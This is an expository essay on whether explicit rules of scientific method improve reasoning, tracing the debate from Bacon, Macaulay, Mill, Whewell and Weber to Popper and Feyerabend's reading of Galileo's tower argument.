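# Does following an explicit method improve reasoning? The case for and against self-conscious scientific method

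## What it means to make a method explicit, and the two arguments about it

An explicit method is a way of reasoning that somebody has stated in words or rules, so that other people can learn it, follow it and criticise it. Philosophers have been writing down methods for science since Aristotle, and in the last century psychologists began running experiments on people who use such methods. Both groups want to know whether following an explicit method improves reasoning. Some argue that it does, because a stated method can be corrected. Others argue that paying attention to one's own method is useless or even harmful, as thinking about the swing can be for a golfer.

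The biologist Peter Medawar, who won a Nobel Prize for work on skin grafts, wrote in *Induction and Intuition in Scientific Thought* (1969) that most scientists are never taught scientific method, and that those who have been taught it "perform no better as scientists than those who have not." He could think of no other branch of learning that "need not be taught or, if taught, need not be learned."

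The statistician Cosma Shalizi quotes this passage in an online notebook, *Scientific Method, and Philosophy of Science* (1997), and asks in brackets whether anyone has actually done a controlled study. The question is fair because Medawar's remark is an impression. The scientists who had taken a course in method were probably few, and nobody had picked them at random. They are probably still few. Holden Thorp (2024) complains in *Teach philosophy of science* that most science degrees have few if any requirements in the history and philosophy of science.

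Paul Meehl, a clinical psychologist who also wrote on the philosophy of science, had already taken up the question in *Philosophy of Science: Help or Hindrance?* (1993). He argued that scientists use principles for judging theories all the time but mostly discuss them openly at unusual moments, such as a crisis, a fierce controversy or a move into a new field, and that philosophers' writings often help then. He left open whether they also help with "normal science", the routine work between upheavals, calling the question "researchable". But he thought that much scientific thinking is poor and that explicit teaching could improve it.

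Researching the question takes more cases than any one observer can keep in mind. Faust and Meehl (2002) point out in *Using Meta-Scientific Studies to Clarify or Resolve Questions* that good methods sometimes fail and bad ones sometimes work, so the link between method and success is only probabilistic. The history of science contains tens of thousands of episodes, so even a procedure that works 1% of the time will supply hundreds of success stories. If, to borrow two of their figures, scientists with training in method succeeded in 5% of their attempts and scientists without it in 2%, the trained scientists would complete a project that needed five successes in a row nearly a hundred times as often. Yet telling the two rates apart takes roughly 600 attempts in each group, by the usual statistical conventions (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference). Medawar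 could have worked his whole career without noticing a difference that large.

Faust and Meehl's remedy is to draw representative samples of past scientific work and calculate which methods were associated with success. They suggest studying, for example, whether scientists' methodological preferences are associated with how well their work turned out. This would be much better than anecdote, but it would not be the controlled study that Shalizi asked about. Scientists who choose to study method may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so a controlled study would have to randomly assign who is taught method.

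### Method, methodology and knowledge that people cannot state

Medawar's complaint was narrower than it looks, because it was about methodology, which is the study of methods and the rules that come out of that study. A recipe for bread is an explicit method. Methodology would be baking the loaf many times to find out whether weighing the flour or measuring it by the cup gives steadier results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Method* adds a level above this, meta-methodology, which covers the values people use to judge the rules, such as objectivity, reproducibility and simplicity. For the baker, a question at that level is whether steady results are worth wanting.

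A scientist can ignore methodology and still routinely depend on explicit methods. Shalizi describes how methods develop within a profession as its members notice that a technique is unreliable in certain circumstances or that a new procedure works better than the old one. Experimenters often take their procedures from statisticians, who act as "lay methodologists". If this is right, Medawar's instructed and uninstructed scientists were both using explicit methods and differed only in whether they had taken a course on the general theory. Finding no gap between them would be weak evidence against explicit method as such. Shalizi also thinks that a good methodology should include either an explanation of why scientists can do without it or an argument that most existing science is unsound.

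Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully state. An experienced baker can feel when dough has been kneaded enough, but an apprentice who asks how to tell will get an answer like "when it feels right". Scientists may know their method in this way, like the character in Molière who discovers that he has been speaking prose all his life. Medawar allowed for this in his 1969 book, where he wrote that scientists' failure to consciously practise a formal methodology is "very poor evidence that no such methodology exists".

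Psychologists make a related distinction between declarative knowledge, which a person can state as facts or rules, and procedural knowledge, which a person shows only by doing something. A child who can recite "cross the laces, tuck one under, pull" has declarative knowledge but may still tie a loose knot. A parent who can tie the same knot in the dark has procedural knowledge, but often has to slow down and watch their own hands before they can explain it. Much procedural knowledge is tacit, but some tacit knowledge, such as the ability to recognise a friend's voice on the telephone, is hardly procedural.

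### The argument from criticism and the argument from skill

The case for explicit method has a slogan of sorts in the philosopher W. V. Quine's phrase that "science is self-conscious common sense". Quine wrote it in passing. The sentence in *Word and Object* (1960) is about scientific vocabulary, which Quine thought of as ordinary language continuing to evolve, only now on purpose. But the thought fits Quine's wider view. In an earlier essay, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* quotes, the scientist has the same sense of evidence as anyone else, "except that the scientist is more careful." ("Self-conscious" here means deliberate. Self-consciousness as attention to oneself, including how one looks to others, is a different thing, and psychologists have studied it separately.) Being careful is not yet the same as having rules, so the argument needs more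 steps than Quine's phrase supplies:

1. Once someone has stated a method, other people can teach it, compare it with rival methods and look for its faults. They can do little of this with a method that stays in one person's head.
2. When people find a fault in a stated method, they can correct it.
3. People who learn the corrected method follow it, and they reason better than they would have done without it. *(This is the premise that evidence has to test.)*
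4. So making methods explicit improves reasoning.

Few people would deny the first two premises. The third can fail in at least two ways. People may learn the rules and go on reasoning as before. Or they may follow the rules and gain nothing, because the rules only describe what they were already doing. Macaulay made this objection to Francis Bacon's rules of induction.

The popular form of the opposing argument is a nursery rhyme, usually credited to Katherine Craster and dated to 1871. A centipede runs about happily until a toad, for fun, asks her which leg moves after which. She thinks it over and ends up lying in a ditch, "Not knowing how to run." The English psychologist George Humphrey retold the story in *The Story of Man's Mind* (1923) and drew a general law from it. He wrote that a man skilled at a trade need not keep his attention on the routine work, and that if he does, "the job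 is apt to be spoiled". He thought the same happens with any well-formed habit, such as walking. Even Karl Popper, a philosopher famous for proposing rules of scientific method, told a similar story. The violinist Bronisław Huberman asked a fellow violinist, Adolf Busch, how he played a certain passage in Beethoven's concerto. Busch said it was quite simple, and then found that he could no longer play it.

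As an argument about reasoning it goes like this:

1. Good reasoning is a skill.
2. A practised skill runs with little attention to its separate steps.
3. Attention to the steps disrupts the skill, in reasoning as much as in running. *(This is the premise that evidence has to test.)*
4. Following an explicit method means attending to the steps.
5. So a good reasoner who follows an explicit method will reason worse.

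A rhyme and a story about a violinist are weak evidence for the third premise, and both concern bodily movement. Experiments on golfers and other athletes have tested the idea properly for bodily skills, but applying it to reasoning is a large extrapolation. Humphrey was writing about routine work and well-formed habits. A detective with a new case, or a physicist with a result that doesn't fit, relies only partly on habit, and it isn't obvious whether an explicit method would interfere with the habitual part or the rest.

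The fourth premise is also open to attack. Ozgun Atasoy, in Scientific American's *Going from Good to Great with Complex Tasks*, accepts that a pianist playing at speed cannot control each muscle, but denies that the only alternative is playing on autopilot. The pianist can attend to something larger, such as the character of a whole phrase. Atasoy cites an experiment in which Ellen Langer and colleagues asked a symphony orchestra to record the finale of Brahms's first symphony twice, once repeating a fine earlier performance and once adding subtle new nuances. The players enjoyed the second version more, and most of the listeners, members of a local chorus, preferred it. Neither instruction directed the players to their finger movements, so the experiment doesn't test the centipede's problem, that attending to each movement disrupts it. It does suggest that a practised performance can gain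 from some kind of attention. The equivalent for reasoning would be a method that is general enough: "consider what would prove you wrong" might do no harm where a rule for every inference would.

### Learning, execution and review

The two arguments don't quite contradict each other, because a method can be explicit at different stages. It can be explicit during learning, when a person acquires the skill; during execution, when the person uses it; or during review, when somebody checks the result.

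Suppose a student has to check proofs in elementary arithmetic, and one is for the claim that the sum of any two odd numbers is even. The proof runs: an odd number has the form 2*k* + 1, where *k* is a whole number, so the sum is (2*k* + 1) + (2*k* + 1) = 4*k* + 2 = 2(2*k* + 1), which is even.

In the learning stage, her teacher gives her a short list of rules for checking proofs. Each line must follow from the one before, things that may differ must have different letters, and the last line must be the claim itself. She practises on proofs in which the teacher has planted mistakes, and says aloud which rule each mistake breaks.

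Execution comes when she checks this particular proof. She can go down the list at every line, which is slow and may make her lose track of the argument, or she can read the proof as an experienced mathematician would and wait for something to look wrong. Suppose she goes down the list, ticks every rule and concludes that the proof is sound.

In the review stage, she or someone else goes back over her ticks. The algebra is correct and the last line looks like the claim, but the tick beside the rule about letters is a mistake. The proof uses *k* for both numbers, so it covers 3 + 3 and 5 + 5 but not 3 + 5. Writing the numbers as 2*k* + 1 and 2*m* + 1 fixes this and gives a sum of 2(*k* + *m* + 1). For 3 and 5, *k* is 1 and *m* is 2, and the formula gives 8.

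She could be explicit at any of these stages without being explicit at the others. Plenty of mathematicians presumably learned by rules, now read proofs without thinking of the rules, and go back to them when a result looks suspicious. Even if every premise of the argument from skill is true, it applies only to execution. It gives no reason to avoid rules while learning, when there is not yet a practised skill to disrupt, or during review, when the performance is over. However, rules learned early may come back to mind later, under pressure, and disrupt the performance. Medawar's puzzle is instead about whether the teaching helps afterwards, and a person could agree with Medawar that it is useless without believing that it does harm.

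It also matters who does the checking. The student who passed the proof once may well pass it again, since she will tend to see what she saw the first time. A classmate who has the list and her ticks hasn't checked the proof before, and can point to the particular tick that is wrong. If she had reported only that the proof looked fine to her, the classmate would have had to start from scratch. The argument from criticism is strongest here, and it needs much less than its third premise, because it's enough that somebody catches the mistake, even if the student doesn't become a better reasoner.

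A stated method can be useful even when it poorly describes how the reasoner got to the result. Medawar argued in a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964), that a scientific paper may be fraudulent in the sense that it "misrepresents the processes of thought" behind the work, even though its facts are right. That is a serious fault for a student who wants to learn from papers how scientists think, but it matters much less to a reader who wants to know whether the conclusion follows from the experiments.

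Isaac Newton's case is similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, historians of Newton's method study both the method implicit in the experiments of the *Opticks* and the explicit Rules for Philosophising in Book III of the *Principia*. Critics, mainly on the European continent, had complained that the theory of gravitation offered no physical cause for the attraction it described. Newton answered them in the Rules by redefining what natural philosophers should be trying to do. He was using the Rules to tell other people how to judge the finished theory, so they are poor evidence of how he reasoned while developing it.

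## Bacon's rules of induction and Macaulay's objection

Francis Bacon, a lawyer who became Lord Chancellor of England, published the *Novum Organum* ("new instrument") in 1620. Its title alludes to the *Organon*, Aristotle's collected works on logic. Bacon thought that people who reason from experience tend to make the same mistake. They look at a few cases, jump to a sweeping principle, and then explain away whatever doesn't fit. Most people who practised induction, which is reasoning from particular cases to a general rule, did little more than count the cases that agreed. They didn't rule out other possible explanations, so Bacon wrote down how to do that.

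### The method applied to heat

Bacon's worked example is an inquiry into what heat is. He wanted to find its "form", meaning the law that makes a thing hot, whether it is a flame or a stack of damp hay.

Bacon began with a table of presence, a list of hot things as unlike one another as possible. Its twenty-seven entries include sunlight, lightning, sparks from flint, quicklime sprinkled with water and fresh horse dung.

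Bacon next made a table of absence. A list of everything that isn't hot would never end, so for each hot thing he looked for a close relative that lacks heat. He paired the sun's warm rays with the moon's, which give no warmth, and red-hot iron with rotten wood, which glows in the dark but stays cool. Sometimes he found no such relative. He knew of no solid body, for example, that doesn't grow warm when rubbed.

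The third table, of degrees, records how heat varies with other things. Animals grow warmer with exercise, an anvil heats up under the hammer, and a fire burns more fiercely when someone works the bellows.

Bacon used the tables to reject candidates for what heat is. If a property is missing from something hot, or present in something cold, or grows while the heat shrinks, then heat cannot consist in that property. The moon's rays are bright but cold, so heat isn't light. Gold is very dense and still gets hot, so heat doesn't consist in being thin or airy. Hot iron warms other bodies without losing weight, so heat isn't a substance that passes from one body to another. He gave fourteen rejections of this kind, a few of them repeats, and said they were only examples.

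He allowed himself a guess only then, and called it the "first vintage". The property that remained was motion. Flames and boiling liquids are always moving, rubbing produces heat, and squeezing a burning coal puts it out. After some refinement he defined heat as "an expansive motion restrained, and striving to exert itself in the smaller particles".

This is a good guess, since physicists now explain heat by the motion of particles. But some of the refinements are wrong. Bacon thought the motion of heat tends to rise, because a poker standing in the fire soon burns a hand that holds it from above. The hand burns because hot air rises past it. Bacon knew that his facts were poor, and admitted that he often had to rely on hearsay or write "Let the experiment be tried" in place of a result.

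A larger gap in the method is that ruling out candidates establishes the survivor only if the list of candidates was complete. A detective who clears five of the six guests has shown that the sixth is guilty only if nobody else was in the house. Bacon saw this problem. He admitted that some of the properties he had rejected were vaguely defined, and he promised nine further aids to the understanding, including a survey of all the natures in the universe. He completed only the first of the nine, which was not the survey.

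Even so, Bacon made a large claim for his method. Drawing a circle freehand takes a steady and practised hand, but drawing one with a compass takes hardly any skill. In the same way, he wrote, his method would "leave little to the acuteness and strength of wit". He offered this as modesty, since it credited the method rather than his own ability. He also conceded that the rules were not strictly necessary. People with a good stock of facts, who put aside received opinions and held back from generalising too early, might fall into his way of reasoning by themselves. But he didn't expect them to hold back, because he thought a mind left to itself always looks first for the cases that agree with its opinions.

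### Macaulay's mince pies

The historian and politician Thomas Babington Macaulay argued in *Francis Bacon* (1837) that nobody needs Bacon's rules of induction. The Victorian Web counts him among several Victorian writers who celebrated Bacon as the founder of an age of useful science, but he thought people had admired Bacon for the wrong thing. He wrote that every human being has always practised induction, including the schoolboy who learns that trout bite best on cloudy days. To show this, he described a man with a stomach ache whose reasoning about the cause follows Bacon's tables.

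In Macaulay's example, a man who has never heard of Bacon follows Bacon's rules to find out what made him ill. He ate mince pies on Monday and Wednesday and lay awake all night with indigestion, which gives him a table of presence. He ate none on Tuesday and Friday and was quite well, which gives him a table of absence. On Sunday he ate a few and felt slightly ill, and on Christmas Day he ate little else for dinner and was in great danger, which gives him a table of degrees. He rules out the brandy he took with the pies, because he has drunk brandy daily for years without harm. He concludes that mince pies do not agree with him, which is what Bacon would call his first vintage.

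Macaulay concluded that Bacon's analysis was correct but of little use. The rules are "not wanted", he wrote, because "they only tell us to do what we are all doing".

The parody is funny because the man is obviously right, and he is obviously right because the problem is easy. He becomes severely ill the same night, after eating one unusual food that he has tried in several amounts. If the pies made him ill only one time in ten, and three weeks later, he would need to keep a diary and know what to write in it.

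The man also mentions no night when he ate pies and slept well, and no bad night without pies. There may have been none, but a man who had already made up his mind about pies might easily forget such nights, and Bacon's rule of rejection requires him to look for them. Macaulay assumed that everybody does this unprompted and Bacon assumed that hardly anybody does, but neither had tested it. The parody shows that the rules are unnecessary where an untaught person gets the answer anyway, but not whether they help in harder cases.

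### William Tell's arrow

The parody rests on a general argument that knowing how you do something doesn't make you better at it. Macaulay wrote that William Tell would have been no likelier to split the apple if he had known that his arrow would follow a parabola. Captain Barclay, who walked a thousand miles in a thousand hours, would have gained nothing from learning the names of his leg muscles. Almost all Londoners use "will" and "shall" correctly though few can state the rules, whereas the Scottish historian William Robertson could have written a treatise on the two words and sometimes misplaced them in print. Macaulay thought the same was true of reasoning, and concluded that the theory of logic "has no tendency whatever to make men good reasoners".

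Macaulay's objection is milder than the centipede's complaint, because he claims that knowing the steps is useless, not that it makes anybody stumble. His evidence is of the same kind as Medawar's. He says he has compared individuals, schools and nations, but he reports none of the comparisons.

The fact that an arrow flies in a parabola gives an archer no instruction to follow. It does imply a rule, "aim higher when the target is further off", which would help a beginner. Facts about Barclay's muscles are like the parabola, while Bacon's tables are like the rule, since they are procedures an investigator can carry out.

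John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic, Ratiocinative and Inductive* (1843), answered a version of the argument already in circulation, that we do not learn to use our muscles by studying their anatomy. He replied that knowledge of anatomy might be very necessary for curing a weak or damaged muscle. He added that people learning a bodily exercise do analyse their movements, as far as they need to tell the right ones from the wrong ones, and he meant to analyse reasoning only to that depth. Of the three stages at which a method can be explicit, Mill was defending learning and review, while the example of Tell with his bow drawn concerns execution.

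Mill was less convincing on whether the rules help a healthy reasoner. He wrote that if every correct inference conforms to certain rules, there is little need to discuss whether a person is more likely to follow them when he knows them. But Macaulay disputed that knowing the rules makes this more likely. His Londoners use "will" and "shall" correctly without knowing the rules, while Robertson knew the rules and still broke them.

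A better reply to Macaulay is that Tell can see where his arrow goes. He knows at once if he shoots too low, and after thousands of arrows he shoots well, with or without a theory. Similarly, a child who misuses "shall" hears everyone else use it correctly. Many errors of reasoning produce no such feedback. If a doctor prescribes a useless medicine for an illness that usually clears up in a week, nearly every patient recovers, and forty years of practice may only make the doctor more confident in it. A rule such as "compare the patients who took it with patients who took nothing" would expose the error.

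Macaulay came close to this point himself when he argued that Bacon's real achievement was to give people a new motive. Earlier philosophers had wanted to win disputes, and careless induction is good enough for that. Bacon persuaded people to want useful inventions, which require careful induction. Craftsmen had always reasoned carefully for the same reason, because careful induction is "indispensable to the making of a good shoe". But a shoemaker can do without written rules because a bad shoe pinches, which reveals the mistake. Macaulay's explanation works for makers of shoes and safety lamps, but much less well for people whose conclusions never meet such a test, however strongly they want to be right.

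### The step for which Macaulay saw no rule

Macaulay also argued, independently of the comparison with skill, that if everybody performs the same induction, something else must explain why some people reach truth and others nonsense. His example of nonsense comes from a judge who used to prove, as an after-dinner joke, that having three names makes a man a Jacobin (a sympathiser with the French Revolution).

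The judge's table of presence listed six radicals with three names each, including Charles James Fox, Samuel Taylor Coleridge, John Horne Tooke and Theobald Wolfe Tone. His table of absence listed six opponents of the Revolution with two names each: William Pitt, John Scott, William Windham, Samuel Horsley, Henry Dundas and Edmund Burke. Macaulay added a table of degrees, noting that three names and Jacobinism were both becoming more common. He then ruled out other causes. Burke and Tone were both Irish, and Horsley and Horne Tooke were both clergymen, so neither trait could be the cause. By this reasoning, having three names was the only remaining explanation for Jacobinism.

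Macaulay located the fault in the number of instances, "a circumstance for which no precise rule can possibly be given", though people often remember him as saying that the missing rule is one for choosing what is relevant. If the judge had made either table a little longer, the names of Tom Paine and William Wyndham Grenville would have destroyed his theory. Macaulay also said that good and bad reasoners differ in patience, attention, sagacity and judgment, and that precepts can do little to give people any of these. He asked what counts as slight evidence, whether ten, fifty or a hundred instances are enough, and how many experiments would have justified Edward Jenner in believing in his smallpox vaccine.

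Macaulay seems wrong to blame the number of examples. Paine refutes the judge's theory that having three names makes people radicals, because he was a radical with two names, wherever he comes on the list. Adding twenty more names picked to fit the theory would not have improved it. The problem is that the judge chose his own examples, and simple rules can prevent that. He could have taken everybody who voted for a certain motion in Parliament, or asked an opponent to supply the names. Bacon also had a rule that applies to Paine, since he held that a single contradictory instance destroys a hypothesis about a form. Karl Popper later put a similar rule at the centre of scientific method.

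Statisticians now have rules for deciding how many instances are enough, which is part of what Macaulay thought no rule could cover. Suppose that half of all unprotected people who share a house with a smallpox patient catch the disease. If ten vaccinated people share a house with a patient and none falls ill, luck alone would produce that result about once in a thousand times, because (1/2)^10 is 1/1,024. Ten people are therefore enough for somebody who accepts that risk of being wrong. Faust and Meehl's figure of about 600 attempts in each group is the same kind of answer. Somebody must still use judgment to choose the acceptable risk and to check that the ten people had not already had smallpox.

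The argument is stronger in the form people remember. The judge cannot learn from Bacon's tables that a man's number of names is a sillier candidate than his religion or his income. Suppose some trait belongs to half of all politicians, at random. The chance that all six radicals have it and all six of their opponents lack it is (1/2)^12, or 1 in 4,096. Someone who checks a few thousand such traits should therefore expect to find about one that separates the two groups perfectly by chance. Most people avoid being misled by such a trait because they have a sense of which traits could matter. That sense comes from knowing a good deal about politics, and it is hard to see how anyone could write it down as a general rule.

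Macaulay also used the argument against the compass, Bacon's promise that his method would level minds. He thought the promise was extravagant, and compared it to the grammarian Lindley Murray announcing that everybody who learned his Grammar would write as well as Dryden. Bacon's philosophy had flourished for two hundred years, Macaulay argued, and the gap between a man of talents and a dunce was as wide as ever. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because hardly anybody had used the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics have found it impractical and too inflexible for working scientists, and that convincing examples of its use are hard to find. Those two centuries therefore can't show whether following the rules helps, though it is a bad sign that so few people chose to follow them.

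Following a method does level differences in ability on a smaller scale. A ten-year-old who has learned long division gets the same answer as a professor, but the method only works for division, just as a compass only draws circles.

### Mill's methods and Whewell's objection

In his preface, Mill listed Macaulay, identified only by "a celebrated article on Bacon", among the eminent writers who had said it was impossible to set out general methods of induction. He said he would answer them as Diogenes answered the philosophers who denied that motion is possible, by getting up and walking.

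John Stuart Mill described four methods for finding causes, two of which are the most important. The method of agreement compares cases in which the effect occurs and looks for the one circumstance they share. The method of difference compares a case in which the effect occurs with one in which it doesn't, where the two are alike in all but one circumstance. That circumstance is then the cause, or a necessary part of it.

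Agreement is the weaker of the two, as Bacon's table of presence shows. Besides fire and sunlight, the table includes pepper, strong vinegar on a wound, and bitter cold, because they all cause a burning sensation. Different causes can produce that sensation, and a search for one cause common to the whole list would have failed because there isn't one.

The method of difference requires more evidence than Macaulay's invalid had. To show that the pies made him ill, he would need to compare two evenings with the same dinner, brandy and bedtime, but with pies on only one. Christmas Day doesn't qualify, because people overeat other foods then too. Few people with a stomach ache make such a comparison, so the method isn't merely a description of what everybody already does.

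Mill meant his methods for judging evidence, not for producing ideas: "Logic neither observes, nor invents, nor discovers; but judges." A surgeon must learn from experience what signs a violent death leaves on a body, but logic can help him decide whether that experience is enough to justify the rules he goes by. Mill agreed that people had judged evidence correctly before there was a science of logic, just as they had put up great buildings before they knew the laws of mechanics. But he thought there were limits to what they could do that way, and that most people, unlike a few geniuses, need either the theory or rules from somebody who understands it. He also believed that great advances in science had usually come with improvements in logic. He cites no cases in that passage, and even if he is right, the advances may have caused the improvements in logic.

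William Whewell, a Cambridge philosopher whose history of the sciences Mill had relied on heavily, objected in 1849 that Mill's methods assume the hard part is already done. They apply to lists of circumstances, some present and some absent, but somebody first has to decide what the circumstances are. Whewell's favourite example was Johannes Kepler, who had excellent records of where Mars had appeared in the sky and worked for years before he saw that the positions lay on an ellipse. Comparing the records would not have revealed the ellipse as a shared circumstance until Kepler had thought of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Whewell called this creative act the "colligation of facts", and thought that Mill and others who neglected it left out an essential part of method.

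Mill replied that even if nobody had ever discovered anything by the four methods, they would still be the only methods of proof. This distinction between discovery and proof is reasonable, and it gives an explicit method a clear use at the review stage. But it doesn't answer Whewell's objection, because the method of difference requires two cases that are alike in every relevant respect but one, and a reasoner can only check the respects that somebody has thought of.

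Macaulay wrote, for example, that the same inductive process led Benjamin Franklin to the nature of lightning and led thousands of people with "less brains than Franklin" to believe in animal magnetism, the invisible fluid with which the physician Franz Anton Mesmer said he cured the sick. The believers had evidence of a sort. Patients whom Mesmer magnetised had fits and felt better, and people whom he left alone did not. In 1784 Franklin sat on a royal commission that investigated animal magnetism. The commissioners had one of Mesmer's pupils magnetise a tree in Franklin's garden, then led a blindfolded boy to several other trees, and he fainted at one that nobody had magnetised.

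So Macaulay was wrong to suppose that Franklin and the believers went through the same process. The commissioners had separated the treatment from the patient's belief in it, which the believers had never done. Noticing that belief was a relevant circumstance took the kind of insight that Whewell said the methods presuppose, and no rule produced it. Once somebody had noticed it, the precaution was easy to put into words, and people of ordinary insight have hidden treatments from patients ever since.

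Liberty Fund's *Mill's System of Logic* notes that Mill's four methods appear in almost every later logic textbook that deals with induction, usually with criticism. Generations of students have learned them, but their place in textbooks isn't evidence that those students reasoned better afterwards.

### Weber on anatomy and walking

The comparison with muscles reappeared in 1906, when the German sociologist Max Weber reviewed a book on the theory of history by the historian Eduard Meyer. The review is translated in *The Methodology of the Social Sciences* (1949). Meyer had opened his book by warning his colleagues not to expect much from methodology, and Weber largely agreed. He wrote that methodology only makes people conscious of means that have already proved their value in practice. Scholars can do fruitful work without it, just as people can walk correctly without knowing any anatomy.

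Weber went further than Macaulay and thought that methodological reflection could do harm. He supported this only with an analogy, in which a person who tried to govern every step by anatomical knowledge would risk stumbling. He was comparing this walker with a scholar who lets methodological reflection determine the *aims* of his research from outside. A historian who decides what to study by asking what a proper science ought to study might well go wrong in this way, but Weber's warning doesn't apply to using a rule to check whether a document is genuine.

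As an exception, Weber allowed that discussions of method can become important for a science when researchers' view of their material shifts so much that they begin to think their old forms of reasoning need revision and grow unsure about the nature of their work. He thought historians were plainly in this position when he was writing. Some of them wanted to turn history into a science of laws, in which classes and nations pass through typical stages and the decisions of individuals hardly count.

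Weber thought that Meyer had defended the older kind of history badly. Meyer argued that natural scientists can predict that dynamite will explode when lit, but not whether a particular person will be hurt, because that depends on chance and free will, which are the business of history. Weber answered that nobody can exactly predict a single event in lifeless nature either, such as the weather on a particular day next year. The difficulty comes from wanting to know one event in all its detail, not from anything special about free will.

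As Weber said, Meyer could go on writing good history while holding this mistaken theory, and would stumble only if he began to take some of his own statements literally. The people at risk were those who might believe the theory, such as a student choosing between the two camps or a historian wondering whether to give up biography to look for historical laws. Weber also thought methodology could protect working scholars from amateurs who impress them with philosophical language. To protect themselves this way, historians have to be able to explain what is wrong with a bad argument about method, and skill in archival research doesn't help with that.

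## Galileo's defence of the moving Earth: Popper and Feyerabend on rules of method

Karl Popper used to open his lectures on scientific method by telling students that no such method exists. As Nola and Sankey explain in *A Selective Survey of Theories of Scientific Method*, he meant that there is no method for discovering new theories, as Bacon had hoped, and none for proving them, as Mill had hoped. Nor did he think any method could show that a theory is even probably true. He thought scientists do have a method of criticism, but that it works only on ideas that someone has put into words.

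Popper explained why in *Objective Knowledge* (1972) by comparing Albert Einstein with an amoeba. Both learn by trial and error. But an amoeba's expectations are part of its body, so if it mistakes poison for food, it dies. Einstein could write an expectation down, look at it as though it were somebody else's, and search it for errors. If he found one, he could give up the theory without dying himself. Popper added that a belief becomes open to criticism when its owner says it aloud, and more so when he prints it, since its critics then need not be his friends or even fair-minded.

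Publishing a theory doesn't expose it to refutation if its author explains away every bad result. Popper proposed rules against this in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, which first appeared in German in 1934. Under one, scientists may add an assumption to save a theory from a bad result only if it makes the theory easier to test. Under another, if other people can repeat an experiment, scientists must either accept its result or produce a counter-experiment, and may not simply complain that the observer was clumsy. Popper also wanted the words in a theory to keep their meanings while scientists are testing it.

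By the 1840s, for example, Uranus was straying from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. They could have saved the theory by saying that Newton's law did not quite hold for Uranus, but that would have made the theory less testable. Urbain Le Verrier proposed instead that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and he calculated its position, so anyone with a good telescope could test his proposal. Johann Galle looked in 1846 and found Neptune within a degree of that position.

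Popper admitted that he could not prove his rules. Someone who would rather protect a favourite theory for ever has a different aim for science, and Popper could only choose not to share it. Paul Feyerabend, an Austrian philosopher who had studied with Popper in London, raised a more damaging objection. He thought that a seventeenth-century scientist who obeyed such rules would have had to give up the idea that the Earth moves.

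### The stone and the tower

Nicolaus Copernicus had proposed in 1543 that the Earth spins once a day and travels round the Sun once a year. Aristotle's followers had an objection that anybody could check with a stone and a tower:

1. If the Earth spins, a tower standing on it moves east very fast.
2. A stone dropped from the top has left the tower, so nothing carries it east any more.
3. The stone should therefore land to the west of the tower.
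4. In fact it lands at the foot, and anyone watching can see it fall straight down.
5. So the Earth does not spin.

If the Earth turned and a falling stone did not share its motion, a stone dropped from 45 metres at Pisa would land about a kilometre away, because the ground there travels that far in the roughly three seconds the stone takes to fall.

Galileo answered the objection in his *Dialogue Concerning the Two Chief World Systems* (1632), a conversation between Salviati, who argues for Copernicus, Simplicio, who argues for Aristotle, and Sagredo, an intelligent layman. Salviati agrees that everybody sees the stone fall straight down, but denies that this settles how it really moves. He points out that people walking along a street at night see the moon glide along the eaves beside them, like a cat running over the tiles, although it is not following them.

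Sagredo then remembers a voyage from Venice to Alexandretta, in what is now Turkey, and imagines a pen on board that could mark its whole path through space. The mark would be one long, nearly smooth curve. But an artist who spent the voyage drawing with that pen would arrive with the same landscapes and animals he would have drawn in port. The pen, the paper and the artist all share the ship's motion, so that motion doesn't show in the drawing. In the same way, the stone, the tower and the spectator may all share the Earth's motion, and the spectator would then see only the part of the stone's motion that he doesn't share, which is the fall.

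This explains why nobody would notice the stone moving east, but not why it should go on moving east after it has left the tower. Salviati therefore has to attack step 2 as well. He says a stone dropped from the mast of a moving ship lands at the foot of the mast, just as it does in harbour. Simplicio asks whether he has made a hundred tests of this, or even one. Salviati says he doesn't need to test it, and gets Simplicio to agree by stages that a ball on a perfectly smooth, level surface would never stop rolling. On a round Earth a level surface is a sphere, so a stone that was already travelling east with the Earth when it was dropped keeps moving east as it falls.

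If this is right, the stone lands at the foot of the tower whether the Earth spins or not. Galileo had shown only that the stone was no evidence against a moving Earth, not that the Earth moves. He was also slightly wrong, because the top of a tower travels in a larger circle than the bottom, and so moves faster. A dropped stone should therefore land a little to the east, by about a centimetre and a half for a tower of 100 metres. In the early 1790s Giovanni Battista Guglielmini dropped balls from a tower in Bologna and measured a small eastward drift, so the experiment the Aristotelians had used against the Earth's motion became evidence for it.

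### Feyerabend's Galileo

Feyerabend made this episode the centre of *Against Method*, which he published in 1975 and was still revising in the 1990s. He had planned it as one half of a debate with his friend Imre Lakatos, an admirer of Popper, but Lakatos died before writing the other half.

According to Feyerabend, the tower argument depends on two assumptions that most people did not recognise as assumptions. One is that people always notice real motion, at least in ordinary cases such as a falling stone. The other is that a body left to itself comes to rest. He called them "natural interpretations", because people learn them together with the words for what they see. Bacon had hoped to remove such preconceptions by careful analysis. Feyerabend thought this impossible, because people cannot remove preconceptions they are unaware of, and without any they could not make out a tower or a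 stone at all.

On this account, Galileo found them by starting from the theory that the stone seemed to refute. He supposed that the Earth moves and asked what else must be false if the stone still lands at the foot of the tower. A scientist who gives up a theory as soon as a repeatable observation contradicts it would never ask this question.

In Feyerabend's account, Galileo broke many other rules of method. He kept Copernicus's theory despite evidence against it that was even more serious than the tower argument. If Copernicus was right, Mars should look about sixty times as large at its nearest as at its farthest, but to the naked eye it looks only four or five times as large. Salviati admits this, and admires Copernicus for being able to "make reason so conquer sense". Galileo said that the telescope removed the difficulty, but Feyerabend objected that he gave no theoretical reason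 to trust a telescope pointed at the sky. According to Feyerabend, Galileo also assumed that motion continues by itself because the Copernicans needed it to. Aristotle's physics had covered growth, decay and changes of quality as well as movement, and Galileo replaced it with a physics of movement alone, which has less content. He also changed the meaning of "motion" while assuring his readers that they had always known the new meaning, which Feyerabend called "propaganda".

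Feyerabend thought that obeying the rules of method would have stopped Galileo, because much of the evidence that later supported Copernicus did not exist in 1632 and could not be collected until new sciences had been founded. The case of Tycho Brahe, the best astronomical observer of the previous generation, makes this plausible, because he took the argument from falling bodies seriously and kept the Earth at rest in his model.

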